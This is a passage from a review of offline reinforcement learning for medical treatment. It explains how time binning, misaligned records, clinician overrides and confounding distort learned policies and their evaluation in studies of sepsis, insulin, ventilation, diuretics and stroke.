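One precaution is to stop a simulation when it reaches conditions the data don't cover. *ALPACA* does this if any measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average in the training data, and gives the learner a reward of zero for that step. The rule checks each measurement separately, so it can miss an impossible combination of plausible values. It may also encourage the learner to end the simulation early. The reward depends on changes in memory, which tends to decline in Alzheimer's disease, so a policy might score higher by stopping than by continuing to lose points. Emerson and colleagues dealt with this problem by subtracting 100,000 points whenever glucose left the possible range.

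Simulators also leave out much of ordinary life. Almost no diabetes simulators can represent exercise, stress or illness, all of which change how much insulin a person needs. A policy trained without any patients who had a fever may recommend a wrong dose with high confidence. This problem affects learners that explore in the simulator as much as those trained on data recorded from it.

Simulators also produce unrealistically accurate records, which include the exact dose and time of every treatment. *MedGym* can add measurement errors, but Wang and colleagues switched them off in all their reported experiments, so the policies received every measurement exactly as the simulator calculated it.

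Even small gaps in the glucose data can worsen a learner's performance. Emerson and colleagues made the sensor fail once or twice a day, for up to half an hour each time. TD3-BC still beat the PID controller, but its time in range fell by 7.3 percentage points, about twice its original advantage. The researchers had filled each gap with the target glucose value, and the learner couldn't distinguish those entries from real readings. None of their tests put wrong insulin doses or times into the training data. Frost and colleagues have used virtual patients to study one such distortion, the sorting of events into fixed blocks of time.

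## When the record does not show what was done to the patient, or when

Hospital staff take readings and change doses at irregular times, but most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for decisions at regular intervals. Researchers therefore usually divide each patient's stay into equal blocks of time (*binning*) and treat each block as one decision. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies and found that 43 had put their data on a regular schedule. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as evenly spaced, and only one modelled the true intervals.

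Research on sepsis usually divides patient data into four-hour blocks. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 studies, 11 of which did this. They trace the practice to the AI Clinician, a learned policy for sepsis that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018.

The AI Clinician divides time into four-hour blocks and records the treatment in each block as the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor. A patient who received a high dose of vasopressor for ten minutes and none afterwards therefore has the same recorded dose as one who received it for the full four hours. Averaging measurements within a block can also hide emergencies. If a patient's glucose readings are 55, 130 and 125, the average is 103, which hides the dangerously low reading of 55.

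### How cause and effect change places

Suppose a patient's glucose averages 130 between 8:00 and noon, with insulin running at 2 units an hour. The afternoon then goes as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:30 | Glucose is 240 |
| 12:44 | Nurse raises insulin from 2 to 5 units an hour |
| 14:00 | Glucose is 200 |
| 15:30 | Glucose is 160 |

The nurse saw a high reading, raised the insulin 14 minutes later, and glucose came down. When the data are averaged over four-hour blocks, the record of that afternoon contains only an average glucose of 200 and an average infusion of about 4.5 units an hour.

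A researcher might pair the afternoon's average glucose with the afternoon's insulin. The nurse then appears to have responded to a glucose of 200, when she saw 240. The average also includes two readings taken after she increased the insulin, so the learner's state contains information that nobody had at the time of the decision, which is called look-ahead bias.

The researcher could instead pair the morning's glucose with the afternoon's insulin and treat the afternoon's glucose as the result. The patient appears to have had a glucose of 130, received more than twice as much insulin, and ended up at 200. A learner could conclude that insulin raises glucose.

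One reading came before the increase and two came after it. Pairing within the block treats all three as coming before the increase, while pairing with the previous block treats them all as coming after. No pairing can fix this, because the block no longer contains the order of events.

*Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) described this kind of bias as a form of confounding, in which something other than the treatment's effect links treatment and outcome. Here the high reading at 12:30 both prompted the extra insulin and raised the afternoon's average.

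### Misaligned sepsis studies

In *Off by a Beat* (2026), Tang, Yao and colleagues studied the effects of pairing within the block. According to Emory University, where Tang works, they found this error in 80% of the papers on reinforcement learning for sepsis that they examined, including their own earlier work.

In simulations based on clinical data, a policy trained on misaligned records recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states and did not change mortality. A policy trained on correctly aligned records reduced simulated mortality by 8–10%. But if the test records contain the same misalignment as the training records, the flawed policy scores well and testing does not reveal the problem.

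Their correction moves the action index back by one step, so that each state is paired with the treatment in the following block. This is also the pairing that made insulin appear to raise glucose in the example above. The harm this does depends on how quickly staff respond. If they usually act within minutes, the reading that prompted a treatment will often be in the same block as the treatment, and the corrected data will place that reading after the treatment. The mortality figures come from a simulation, so they are better evidence that alignment matters than of how many lives a corrected policy would save.

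### How often the order reverses

Frost and colleagues measured this in MIMIC-IV, using 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin. They looked for glucose readings that had probably prompted a change in treatment. In 39,342 cases, a reading above 180 mg/dL preceded an increase in insulin by a median of 14 minutes. In another 2,049, a reading below 70 mg/dL preceded a reduction or stop by a median of 8 minutes.

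They then divided the records into blocks of one to four hours and paired each block's insulin with the previous block's glucose. More than 70% of the readings fell in the same block as the response, so they were treated as coming after the decision instead of before it. This share rose with the length of the block, about as one would expect from the delays. If the timing is random, a response 14 minutes after a reading has a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour block and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour block.

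The count probably overstates how often a learner would be misled. If glucose was already high in the previous block, the binned record would still show high glucose before the insulin increase. But the audit also found that averaging hid many high and low readings, and that some blocks merged two or more dose changes into one.

Delays much shorter than four hours can matter with insulin. In *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control*, glucose checks more than 12 minutes late contributed to 67% of low-glucose events. A learner given only four-hour averages could not distinguish late checks from punctual ones.

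### Binned records in a simulated trial

Frost and colleagues used their 30 virtual patients to test whether binning leads to worse treatment, with 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. They changed the UVA/Padova simulator so that decisions came at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours.

The researchers generated the data with a version of their trained policy that scored about 70–80% as well as the best one, deliberately leaving room for improvement. The data covered 10 million ten-minute steps, or about 190 years of simulated treatment.

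They prepared these records in four ways. One version kept the true decision times, one counted every ten-minute step as a separate decision, and the other two used two-hour and four-hour blocks. They trained behaviour cloning, IQL and CQL 50 times each on every version, then used the resulting policies to treat the test patients for up to 48 hours.

When trained with the true decision times, IQL and CQL clearly beat the policy that supplied the data. With four-hour blocks, all three methods did worse than that policy, and up to 60% worse than they did with the true times. Two-hour blocks reduced performance less, but still no method beat that policy.

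Even behaviour cloning, which only copies past treatment, failed when it was trained on binned records. Nearly all its test runs ended early because glucose fell below 10 or rose above 600 mg/dL. The clones had copied a treatment pattern that appeared in the binned records but that the original policy never followed.

Treating every ten minutes as a separate decision avoids the reversal, but it caused other problems. With these records, only IQL improved on the original policy, and only modestly. A policy trained this way learns to choose doses that can be changed ten minutes later. If it then has to wait two hours, a dose that would have been safe for a short time may become dangerous. The policy also has more chances to make mistakes, because ten-minute steps divide 48 hours of treatment into 288 decisions, compared with an average of about 44 under the original policy.

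The researchers also used fitted Q-evaluation to predict how well each policy would do. The predictions were reasonably accurate for policies trained on the true times or the ten-minute steps. For policies trained on the binned records, the predicted results were 1.5 to 3 times better than the actual results. The evaluation used the same binned records as the training, so it repeated the same errors. A hospital that relied on these predictions could start a human trial of a policy worse than its current treatment.

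The trial does not separate the possible causes of the decline. A policy trained on four-hour blocks had to make decisions at most two hours apart, so some of its poor performance may come from the unfamiliar intervals rather than from reversed events. The intervals were also random, whereas real nurses check more often when they are worried about a patient. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that binning may do less harm to real records, which contain more measurements than the simulator provides.

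### Shorter blocks

If long blocks cause the problem, shorter ones may solve it. Sun and Tang compared blocks of one, two, four and eight hours, using records of 18,377 intensive care stays by patients with sepsis. They paired each state with the treatment in the next block, trained policies with BCQ, and tested every policy on records divided into blocks of each length.

The differences between the policies were small. On test records in one-hour blocks, the estimated survival rate was 96.3% for the main policy trained with two-hour blocks and 93.3% for the one trained with eight-hour blocks, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The clinicians' rate was 94.1%. On test records in four-hour blocks, all four policies had estimated survival rates between 94.4% and 94.9%. Sun and Tang conclude that blocks of one or two hours worked best overall, but they rely on estimates from binned records,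 and Frost and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust such estimates.

Shorter blocks also divide each stay into more decisions, which makes a policy harder to evaluate. The test set had about 2,750 stays. Depending on the policy, the effective sample size was 306 to 341 with eight-hour blocks and 26 to 50 with one-hour blocks.

Long blocks can also affect which patients a study includes. To compare the same patients throughout, Sun and Tang kept only records that covered at least eight hours. This excluded anyone who died or left intensive care sooner, some of whom would have been among the most urgent cases.

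### Recommended, ordered and given

A record with accurate times can still show a treatment the patient did not receive. A protocol or algorithm recommends a dose, a clinician orders one, and a nurse gives one. These doses can differ, and a database may hold any of the three. Outside hospital, the patient also has to take the drug. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a World Health Organization estimate that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%.

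In *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control*, nurses overrode 23 of the protocol's 194 recommendations, lowering the insulin rate 15 times and raising it eight times. In one case, the protocol recommended 6 units an hour for three hours and the nurse gave 3 units an hour for two hours. A database of recommendations would show 18 units, but the patient received 6 before the next decision.

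Even a 12% override rate, if it applied independently to each of 12 decisions, would leave only about 22% of patients receiving the recommended treatment throughout. Staff follow many protocols less than 88% of the time. *Prospective evaluation of a dynamic insulin infusion algorithm* cites studies in which nurses followed new protocols between 55% and 88% of the time. In its own data, most low-glucose episodes came after staff had departed from the algorithm. Those departures may have caused the episodes, but staff may also depart more often when a patient's glucose is hard to control.

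A hospital unit can change how strictly nurses must follow a protocol without changing the protocol's name. In *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit*, low-glucose episodes led the unit to change its protocol from "binding" to "guiding" and to encourage nurses to compare its advice with their own assessment. A researcher who treated the records from before and after this change as coming from one policy would be mixing two different policies.

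Studies often leave out the information needed to detect such differences. *Electronic Glycemic Management Systems Versus Conventional Insulin Infusion Protocols in Diabetic Ketoacidosis* reviews studies comparing software with conventional protocols for treating a dangerous complication of diabetes. Three of these studies did not report how often staff followed the software or the conventional protocol. In one of the three, patients in both groups may have received extra insulin outside the system being tested.

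### Six units for 100 patients

Suppose an algorithm recommends six units of insulin for each of 100 patients. Nurses give six units to 70 of them, but judge the other 30 to be fragile and give them three.

| Dose given | Patients | Glucose fell too low | Would have fallen too low on six units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six units | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| Three units | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 19 |

A database of recommendations would show 100 patients on six units, ten of whom had low glucose. A database of the doses given would show low glucose in 7 of 70 patients on six units and 3 of 30 on three units. The rate for six units is 10% either way. But giving six units to all 100 patients would have caused 19 episodes of low glucose, because 12 of the fragile patients would have had one instead of three. A researcher could not work out the last column from either database.

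The recommendation figures still correctly describe what happens when the algorithm recommends six units and these nurses can reduce the dose. They stop being correct if the hospital connects the algorithm directly to a pump, or if the nurses come to trust it enough to stop reducing the dose for fragile patients.

In the figures for doses given, three units and six units look equally risky. Six units lowers glucose more, so a learner would probably prefer it for everyone. This is *confounding by indication*, which arises when sicker patients get different treatment. The nurses gave the smaller dose to the patients at higher risk, and its benefit happened to cancel out their extra risk.

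Copying the old policy, the usual fallback in safe policy improvement, is therefore not safe if the records show what was recommended rather than what was done. In this example, an automated policy that always gave the recommended six units would nearly double the number of episodes.

Recording fragility would help the learner find that fragile patients did reasonably well on three units. It still could not learn that six units would cause low glucose in 40% of them, because none of them received that dose. The safest response would be to keep giving those patients three units, as the nurses did.

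### When clinicians follow only part of the advice

The nurses in this example improved on the algorithm, but a mixture of two policies can also be worse than either one. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the treatment that patients receive as

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × current practice

Here θ (theta) is the *adherence level*, the probability that a clinician follows the algorithm's recommendation. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that even when clinicians rarely depart from the recommendations, the results can be far worse than those of either the algorithm or current practice.

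This can happen when one part of a treatment is safe only if another part follows. Suppose clinicians currently start insulin at 2 units an hour and leave it there, which works for 80% of patients. An algorithm recommends starting at 5 units and cutting the rate an hour later, which works for 90%. Starting at 5 units without the later cut works for only 20%.

If clinicians follow each recommendation 80% of the time, 64% of patients get the high rate and the later cut, and 16% get the high rate without the cut. The remaining 20% start at 2 units and stay there. The overall success rate is 76.8%, lower than if the hospital had never introduced the algorithm. The algorithm improves on current practice only if adherence is above about 86%, which is close to the top of the range reported for insulin protocols.

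Suppose that starting at 3 units and not changing the rate works for 84% of patients. With perfect adherence, this would be worse than the algorithm's original advice. With 80% adherence, it succeeds 83.2% of the time, which is better than both the original advice and current practice. It remains the best recommendation until adherence reaches about 91%.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's method looks for the recommendation that gives the best result at a given adherence level. They show that this reduces to a standard decision problem, which existing algorithms can solve efficiently. If the model is right, the result is no worse than current practice, because recommending current practice is always an option. They also cite a test outside medicine, in which Alibaba changed its recommended box sizes for orders where warehouse workers were likely to reject the original advice. Packing time fell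 by 4.5%.

The simplest version assumes that clinicians are equally likely to follow the advice in every state. In the six-unit example, adherence was 70%, but the nurses chose which 30 patients got the smaller dose. If they had picked them at random, about 21 of the fragile patients would have received six units, and there would have been at least 14 episodes of low glucose instead of ten. A single adherence level therefore leaves out the effect of the nurses' judgement. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the model to let adherence vary with the patient's state and the recommended action, but someone then has to estimate how it varies.

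### Learning from overrides

Clinicians' reasons for overriding a learner's advice could help the learner improve it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for using these reasons in chronic illness care. It divides overrides into five types, each calling for a different change.

| Reason for the override | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient has told the doctor about not taking a drug | The information in the state |
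| Clinical judgement | A doctor rejects a drug because the patient's potassium is high | The estimated value of the treatment |
| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug during the visit | Nothing |
| Local protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The model of local rules |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill |

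Singh and colleagues worry most about confusing a lack of skill with disagreement. Suppose guidelines recommend a drug for heart failure, but 35 of 50 clinicians refuse to start it because they are unsure how. A learner that treated every override as a vote against the drug would stop recommending it. They call this *suppression bias*. To prevent it, their model gives more weight to the choices of capable clinicians:

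P(clinician prefers a′ to r) = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)])

Here r is the recommended action, a′ is the alternative and R is the value of an action. The function σ converts any number into a probability, and β is larger for clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. If the alternative is better by 1 point, a clinician with a β of 2 prefers it 88% of the time and one with a β of 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time. An override by the more skilled clinician is therefore stronger evidence that the advice was wrong.

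Acceptance can be uninformative too. A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without much thought provides little evidence that any of them was right.

The heart failure example works because independent evidence supports the drug. A newly learned insulin policy usually lacks such evidence. If a learner attributed the 30 reduced doses to inexperienced nurses, it would keep recommending six units to the patients most likely to be harmed. Clinicians do not normally label their overrides, so the learner has to infer the reasons from patterns of behaviour, and a wrong inference could lead it to discount the most important warnings.

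The value R in this model also depends on how the clinic is paid, so the learner could recommend different treatments for identical patients under different contracts. Singh and colleagues developed the framework from their company Altitude's work in clinics. They have not yet reported tests of the framework's predictions, so it is still a proposal and does not show that learning from overrides makes treatment safer.

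### Keeping better records

The timing problem has a fairly direct remedy, which is to keep the true times. Frost and colleagues did this in their trial with a *semi-Markov decision process*, a version of the usual framework that allows the interval between decisions to vary. The relation for Q values becomes

Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ^Δt × V(s′)]

Δt is the time until the next decision, and r is the discounted sum of the rewards collected in between. With a discount factor of 0.999 per minute, the next state's value is multiplied by 0.986 if the next decision comes after 14 minutes, and by 0.79 if it comes after four hours. The training data therefore include how long each dose lasted, and they show the glucose of 240 before the increase in insulin.

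Preserving the recorded times only works if they are accurate. According to Emory University's account of *Off by a Beat*, staff may not enter data in real time. If a nurse increases an insulin infusion at 12:44 but enters the change at 15:45, the method will preserve the mistake, and the fall in glucose will appear to come before the increase in insulin. A pump that logs times automatically would avoid this particular error.

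Databases should also record the recommended, ordered and given doses separately, each with its own time. *Personalised insulin calculator enables safe and effective correction of hyperglycaemia* does part of this in a study of patients who needed insulin before a scan. The researchers grouped patients separately if the doctor prescribed a dose that differed from the calculator's by about a unit or more. They analysed all patients together, and also analysed only those whose doctors followed the calculator. The first analysis describes the calculator as doctors used it, while the second is closer to a test of the calculator's own doses but is still open to bias, since the doctors chose which doses to change.

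Singh and colleagues' format likewise stores the recommendation, the clinician's response, the action and the outcome as separate entries. In the six-unit example, this record would show that nurses had reduced the dose for 30 patients. A short note of the reason would be even more useful, because researchers could learn from it that they should add fragility to the state.

Before using a policy, a hospital can also check how the expected results change with clinicians' adherence, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet recommend. The policy that starts insulin at 5 units an hour looks best assuming that clinicians will always make the later cut. A check at 80% adherence would show that it does worse than the treatment it replaces.

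## Retrospective studies: learned policies judged on hospital records

Most medical studies of offline reinforcement learning rely on hospital records alone. Researchers learn a policy from one group of past patients and judge it on another, without changing anyone's treatment.

Researchers usually judge a learned policy in one or both of two ways. Off-policy evaluation estimates the return the policy would have earned. Researchers also measure *concordance*, the agreement between the treatment a patient received and the one the policy would have recommended, and count it in the policy's favour if patients died less often when their treatment was concordant. Doctors may find this comparison easier to interpret because it uses recorded deaths rather than a reward scale that researchers devised. But patients weren't assigned to follow the policy, so those whose doctors happened to agree with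 it may have differed from the others in ways that affected their survival.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues' AI Clinician made this design well known in 2018. Every four hours, it chose one of 25 dose combinations for treating sepsis, with five levels of intravenous fluid and five of vasopressor. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days later. The learned policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' treatment under weighted importance sampling, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

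Later researchers found problems in the data as well as the evaluation, including the misaligned time blocks. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, rebuilt most of the dataset with several changes. They removed the fluid given in each four-hour block from the patient's state because it was part of the action the policy was supposed to choose. They excluded patients with gaps in their records because the original data treated the readings on either side of a gap as consecutive. They also replaced 90-day mortality with death in hospital, which is more closely connected to treatment in intensive care.

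The most worrying advice from sepsis policies of this period was to treat the sickest patients less, as in the example from Riachi and colleagues, where the records lacked similar untreated patients. Confounding by indication can lead to the same advice even when the records contain many patients on each treatment.

Suppose a learner groups 200 patients into one state because the records omit whatever separates the moderately ill from the severely ill.

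| Patients | Low dose | Deaths | High dose | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Severely ill | 10 | 6 (60%) | 90 | 45 (50%) |
| All | 90 | 14 (16%) | 110 | 46 (42%) |

The high dose is better for both groups, but doctors gave it mostly to the severely ill, so it has the higher overall death rate. A learner trained only on the bottom row will recommend the low dose for everyone. Off-policy evaluation based on the same row would predict about 31 deaths among the 200 patients for this policy. If the death rates for each group hold, 70 would die, compared with 60 under the doctors' treatment and 55 if everyone received the high dose.

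### When agreement means an easier patient

Concordance has a similar weakness. AIVE is a model that controls ventilation while patients wake from general anaesthesia. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control* reports that outcomes were worse when clinicians' ventilation differed more from AIVE's. This could be because AIVE's advice was good, or because the clinicians differed from it more when patients were difficult to treat. If a patient's oxygen level keeps falling, an anaesthetist will depart from the usual settings, and the patient may do badly whatever the settings.

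Suppose a policy always recommends the standard ventilator setting, and that the setting has no effect on survival. Of 100 patients who are easy to ventilate, 80 receive the standard setting, and 10 of the 100 die. Of 100 who are difficult to ventilate, 20 receive it, and 40 of the 100 die. If deaths are spread evenly within each group, 8 of the 80 easy patients who received the standard setting die, as do 8 of the 20 difficult ones. These 100 concordant patients, whose treatment matched the policy, have a death rate of 16%, compared with 34% for the other 100. Following the policy appears to halve mortality only because most of the concordant patients were easy to ventilate.

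Researchers try to correct for this with *inverse probability weighting*. They estimate how likely each patient was to get the treatment they received, then give more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for someone like them. In this example, the 20 easy patients on unusual settings would count as 100, and so would the 20 difficult patients on the standard setting. Both weighted death rates would then be 25%, and the false benefit would disappear. The correction works only if the records show which patients were difficult to ventilate.

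### Vasopressin for septic shock

One recent study used both methods to judge a policy for septic shock, in which an infection causes dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add another, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established the best time to start the second drug.

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that decides every hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other US hospitals. The table covers those 10,217 patients, and its lower rows describe only the patients whom each policy would start on vasopressin.

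| | Clinicians | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ-failure score | 9 | 7 |

The policy and the clinicians differed mainly in how many patients they selected for the drug. The policy recommended it for 8,884 patients and clinicians gave it to 3,186, so at least 5,698 patients for whom the policy recommended the drug did not get it.

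The policy scored better under weighted importance sampling in the external hospitals. In the smaller California test group, its estimated advantage was 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −48 to 129, so the policy could have been much worse.

The concordance analysis compared hours when the clinician's decision matched the policy with hours when it did not. After inverse probability weighting, the odds of death were 19% lower when they matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). For scale, about 41% of the external patients died in hospital, and 19% lower odds would correspond to a risk of roughly 36%.

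However, an hour also counted as concordant if the policy did not recommend vasopressin and the clinician did not give it. The policy recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients who received it at some point, but only 338 of them (14%) started it in the recommended hour. Far fewer patients received the recommended plan than readers might assume from the total of 14,453.

### How much hidden confounding would it take?

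The *E-value* measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain an association completely. For a risk ratio (RR) above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

When an outcome is common, researchers often approximate the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. If the result is below 1, they invert it before calculating the E-value. For OVISS, the approximation is √0.81 = 0.90, which inverts to 1.11 and gives an E-value of 1.46, as Kalimouttou and colleagues report.

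An unrecorded factor could therefore produce the whole association if it were linked to both concordance and survival by a factor of 1.46. For the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, the figure is about 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. The model did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, for instance by draining an abscess, and either could plausibly have an effect of that size. Kalimouttou and colleagues also suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of closer monitoring, which could itself improve survival.

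They checked for confounding by using an outcome that the policy should not affect, whether a death fell in an odd- or even-numbered time block. They found no association, but this test cannot detect confounding by severity, the most likely problem. Sicker patients die more often in both odd and even blocks, so severity could distort the main result without changing this one.

Patients whose treatment agreed with the policy also had 53% lower odds of needing dialysis. Vasopressin may help the kidneys by raising the pressure at which they filter blood. But the difference in odds is very large to attribute to whether and when doctors add a second vasopressor, and these patients may instead have been healthier to begin with.

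The result also depended on choices in the analysis. It was not statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour blocks or weighted every part of the reward equally. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio rose to 0.91, and its confidence interval included 1, which means no benefit. Some difference is understandable, because with hourly steps that change reduces the weight of a reward 24 hours later from 79% to 29%. Still, a doctor deciding whether to give vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients would want a result that held under these changes.

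### Ventilator settings

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, trained a policy called VentAI on 11,943 periods of mechanical ventilation. It chose the oxygen concentration, the volume of each breath and the pressure left in the lungs between breaths. Its estimated return was 83.3, compared with 51.1 for physicians. In a second dataset with more than twice as many ventilation periods, VentAI's estimated return was 84.1.

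Similar results in two datasets make a lucky sample less likely, but they do not rule out confounding. If doctors everywhere use higher oxygen concentrations for patients with failing lungs, high oxygen will be associated with death in every hospital's records. This limitation also applies to OVISS, where the association with mortality was consistent across the external datasets.

VentAI also recommended more changes of settings per patient than clinicians made, which leaves fewer patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout.

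VentPilot also learns from intensive care doctors' preferences. Researchers from hospitals in South Korea and the United States published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026. They developed the system with data from 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 others at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose group works on such methods, describes the results.

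After weighting, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in the smaller Seoul group and 3.1 more in the Mayo Clinic group. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot over clinicians, but that result is in reward points and was not used to calculate the differences in days.

Bihorac points out that agreement may be more common when a patient's course is easier to manage. The outcome measure could also distort the comparison. Studies usually count ventilator-free days over about four weeks and give patients who die a score of zero. If survivors average 20 ventilator-free days, a group with a death rate 10 percentage points lower will average two more days, even if the ventilator settings made no difference. An advantage of three to five days could therefore arise partly because one group was less likely to die in the first place.

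### Changing treatment in two states out of 60

A policy that departs from clinicians less often is easier to evaluate. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid through the kidneys. Its method, PROP-RL, decides once a day whether a patient should receive one.

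The study used 36,570 hospital stays by adults who needed extra oxygen within a day of admission. The researchers trained the policy on stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019. Testing on a later year is more realistic than a random split because a hospital would also use the policy on future patients.

The researchers condensed 243 features into 60 states and trained a policy using BCQ and a penalty for uncertain predictions. They then looked for states in which the choice of treatment made little difference to the predicted outcome, and the final policy deferred to clinicians in 36 of these. In another 22 states, it recommended what most clinicians already did. In the remaining two, it always recommended a diuretic, which clinicians had given only about a third of the time.

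Unlike SPIBB, PROP-RL does not recommend changing a clinician's decision when the predicted benefit is small, even if the records contain thousands of examples of the alternative. This also avoids unnecessary alerts, which doctors might learn to ignore.

Across all stays from 2019, estimated mortality was 5.7% under the policy and 6.2% under clinicians. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two disputed states, it was 2.2% under the policy and 3.8% under clinicians. The policy's estimated benefit is therefore about 35 fewer deaths in the full test set and 34 fewer in the smaller group, so nearly all of it comes from stays that involve those two states.

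The effective sample size was 3,168 for the full test set and 550 for the smaller group, whereas it was below 20 for the sepsis policies that Matsson and colleagues evaluated. When Lee and colleagues removed the step that defers to clinicians, all of their policies had effective sample sizes below 10% of the validation data, so they could not reliably evaluate any of them.

Data preparation also affected the results. With one split of the training data and one definition of the states, the learned policy's estimated mortality was as high as 7.5%, above the clinicians'. The policy with an estimated mortality of 5.7% came from repeating the process over ten splits and choosing among several state definitions. A researcher who tried only one split could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same records.

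A large effective sample size does not prevent confounding. Patients in the two disputed states were older than average and had signs of both excess fluid and mild kidney impairment. Clinicians may have withheld diuretics from those whose kidneys were getting worse. If so, the untreated patients were already more likely to die, which would make the diuretic look better than it was. The finding is useful because it identifies a specific group of patients about whom doctors disagree, but we cannot tell from the records which doctors were right.

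### A benefit that disappeared

The preprint *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how a convincing result can come from the way researchers define the reward. Rhee, who works for the Seoul company JLK, analysed records from 20 South Korean hospitals, covering 44,894 people with strokes caused by blocked arteries. A learned policy chose among six combinations of treatments, such as antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, at two points in each patient's care.

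The outcome was disability three months after the stroke, scored on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The initial reward was the negative of this score divided by 6, with 0.3 subtracted for death and 0.1 added for a score of 0 or 1. Little disability therefore produced a high reward, whether the treatment had helped or the stroke had been mild.

Rhee then built a model that predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment. It explained 70% of the variation in disability. The adjusted reward was

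reward = −(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6

Suppose one patient is expected to score 4 and does, while another is expected to score 1 but scores 2. Ignoring the extra terms, the original rewards are −0.67 and −0.33, so the first patient's treatment looks worse. The adjusted rewards are 0 and −0.17, because the first patient did as well as expected and the second did worse.

Rhee used CQL to learn the policies and fitted Q-evaluation to compare them with physicians' treatment.

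| Reward | Estimated gain over physicians | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability adjusted for prognosis | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration both adjusted | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

The gain is only about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, despite its p value of 0.0002. After both adjustments, it shrinks to 0.015 of a point and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

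Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the reward contains information about how ill patients were initially. But in an exact calculation, subtracting each patient's predicted disability should not change the estimated gain, because both policies start with the same patients and the subtraction shifts both values by the same amount.

The drop therefore suggests that the original estimate was flawed. The fitted model may have failed to separate the effect of treatment from that of severity. The state may also have left out information about severity, since it contained 421 features while the model that predicted disability used 743. If doctors used some of the missing information to choose treatments, the adjustment could remove confounding that the state did not control for.

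The adjusted reward also leaves out the separate terms for death and good recovery, which could account for part of the drop. A second experiment avoids this problem because neither version of its reward had those terms. Using disability after one year in 35,744 patients, Rhee found a gain of +0.0133 before adjustment and −0.0004 after.

Adjustment can also remove some of a treatment's real benefit if treatment is closely related to the features that predict disability. Rhee estimates this loss at no more than 27%. Correcting for a loss of 27% would raise the three-month gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still less than 0.03 of a point on the disability scale.

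The unadjusted result with the deterioration penalty had an E-value of 18.4, far above the 1.46 in OVISS. However, Rhee calculated it by dividing the gain by its standard error and converting the result into a risk ratio. If repeated runs agree closely, this method can produce a very high E-value even when the benefit is tiny. An E-value calculated this way is therefore a poor measure of how easily a confounder could explain the gain.

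A separate analysis that didn't use reinforcement learning found no significant reduction in repeat strokes with any of the treatments compared. The hospitals also had little room for improvement, since more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, already received the anticoagulants that guidelines recommend. The null result applies to these drug choices in specialist hospitals, and a learned policy might find more to improve where treatment varies more.

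### When random treatment scores well

At a minimum, an evaluation method should give bad treatment a low score. Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis data, varying the learning algorithm, the reward and the method of evaluation. The ranking of the algorithms changed with these choices, and in some cases a policy that picked treatments at random scored higher than the learned ones.

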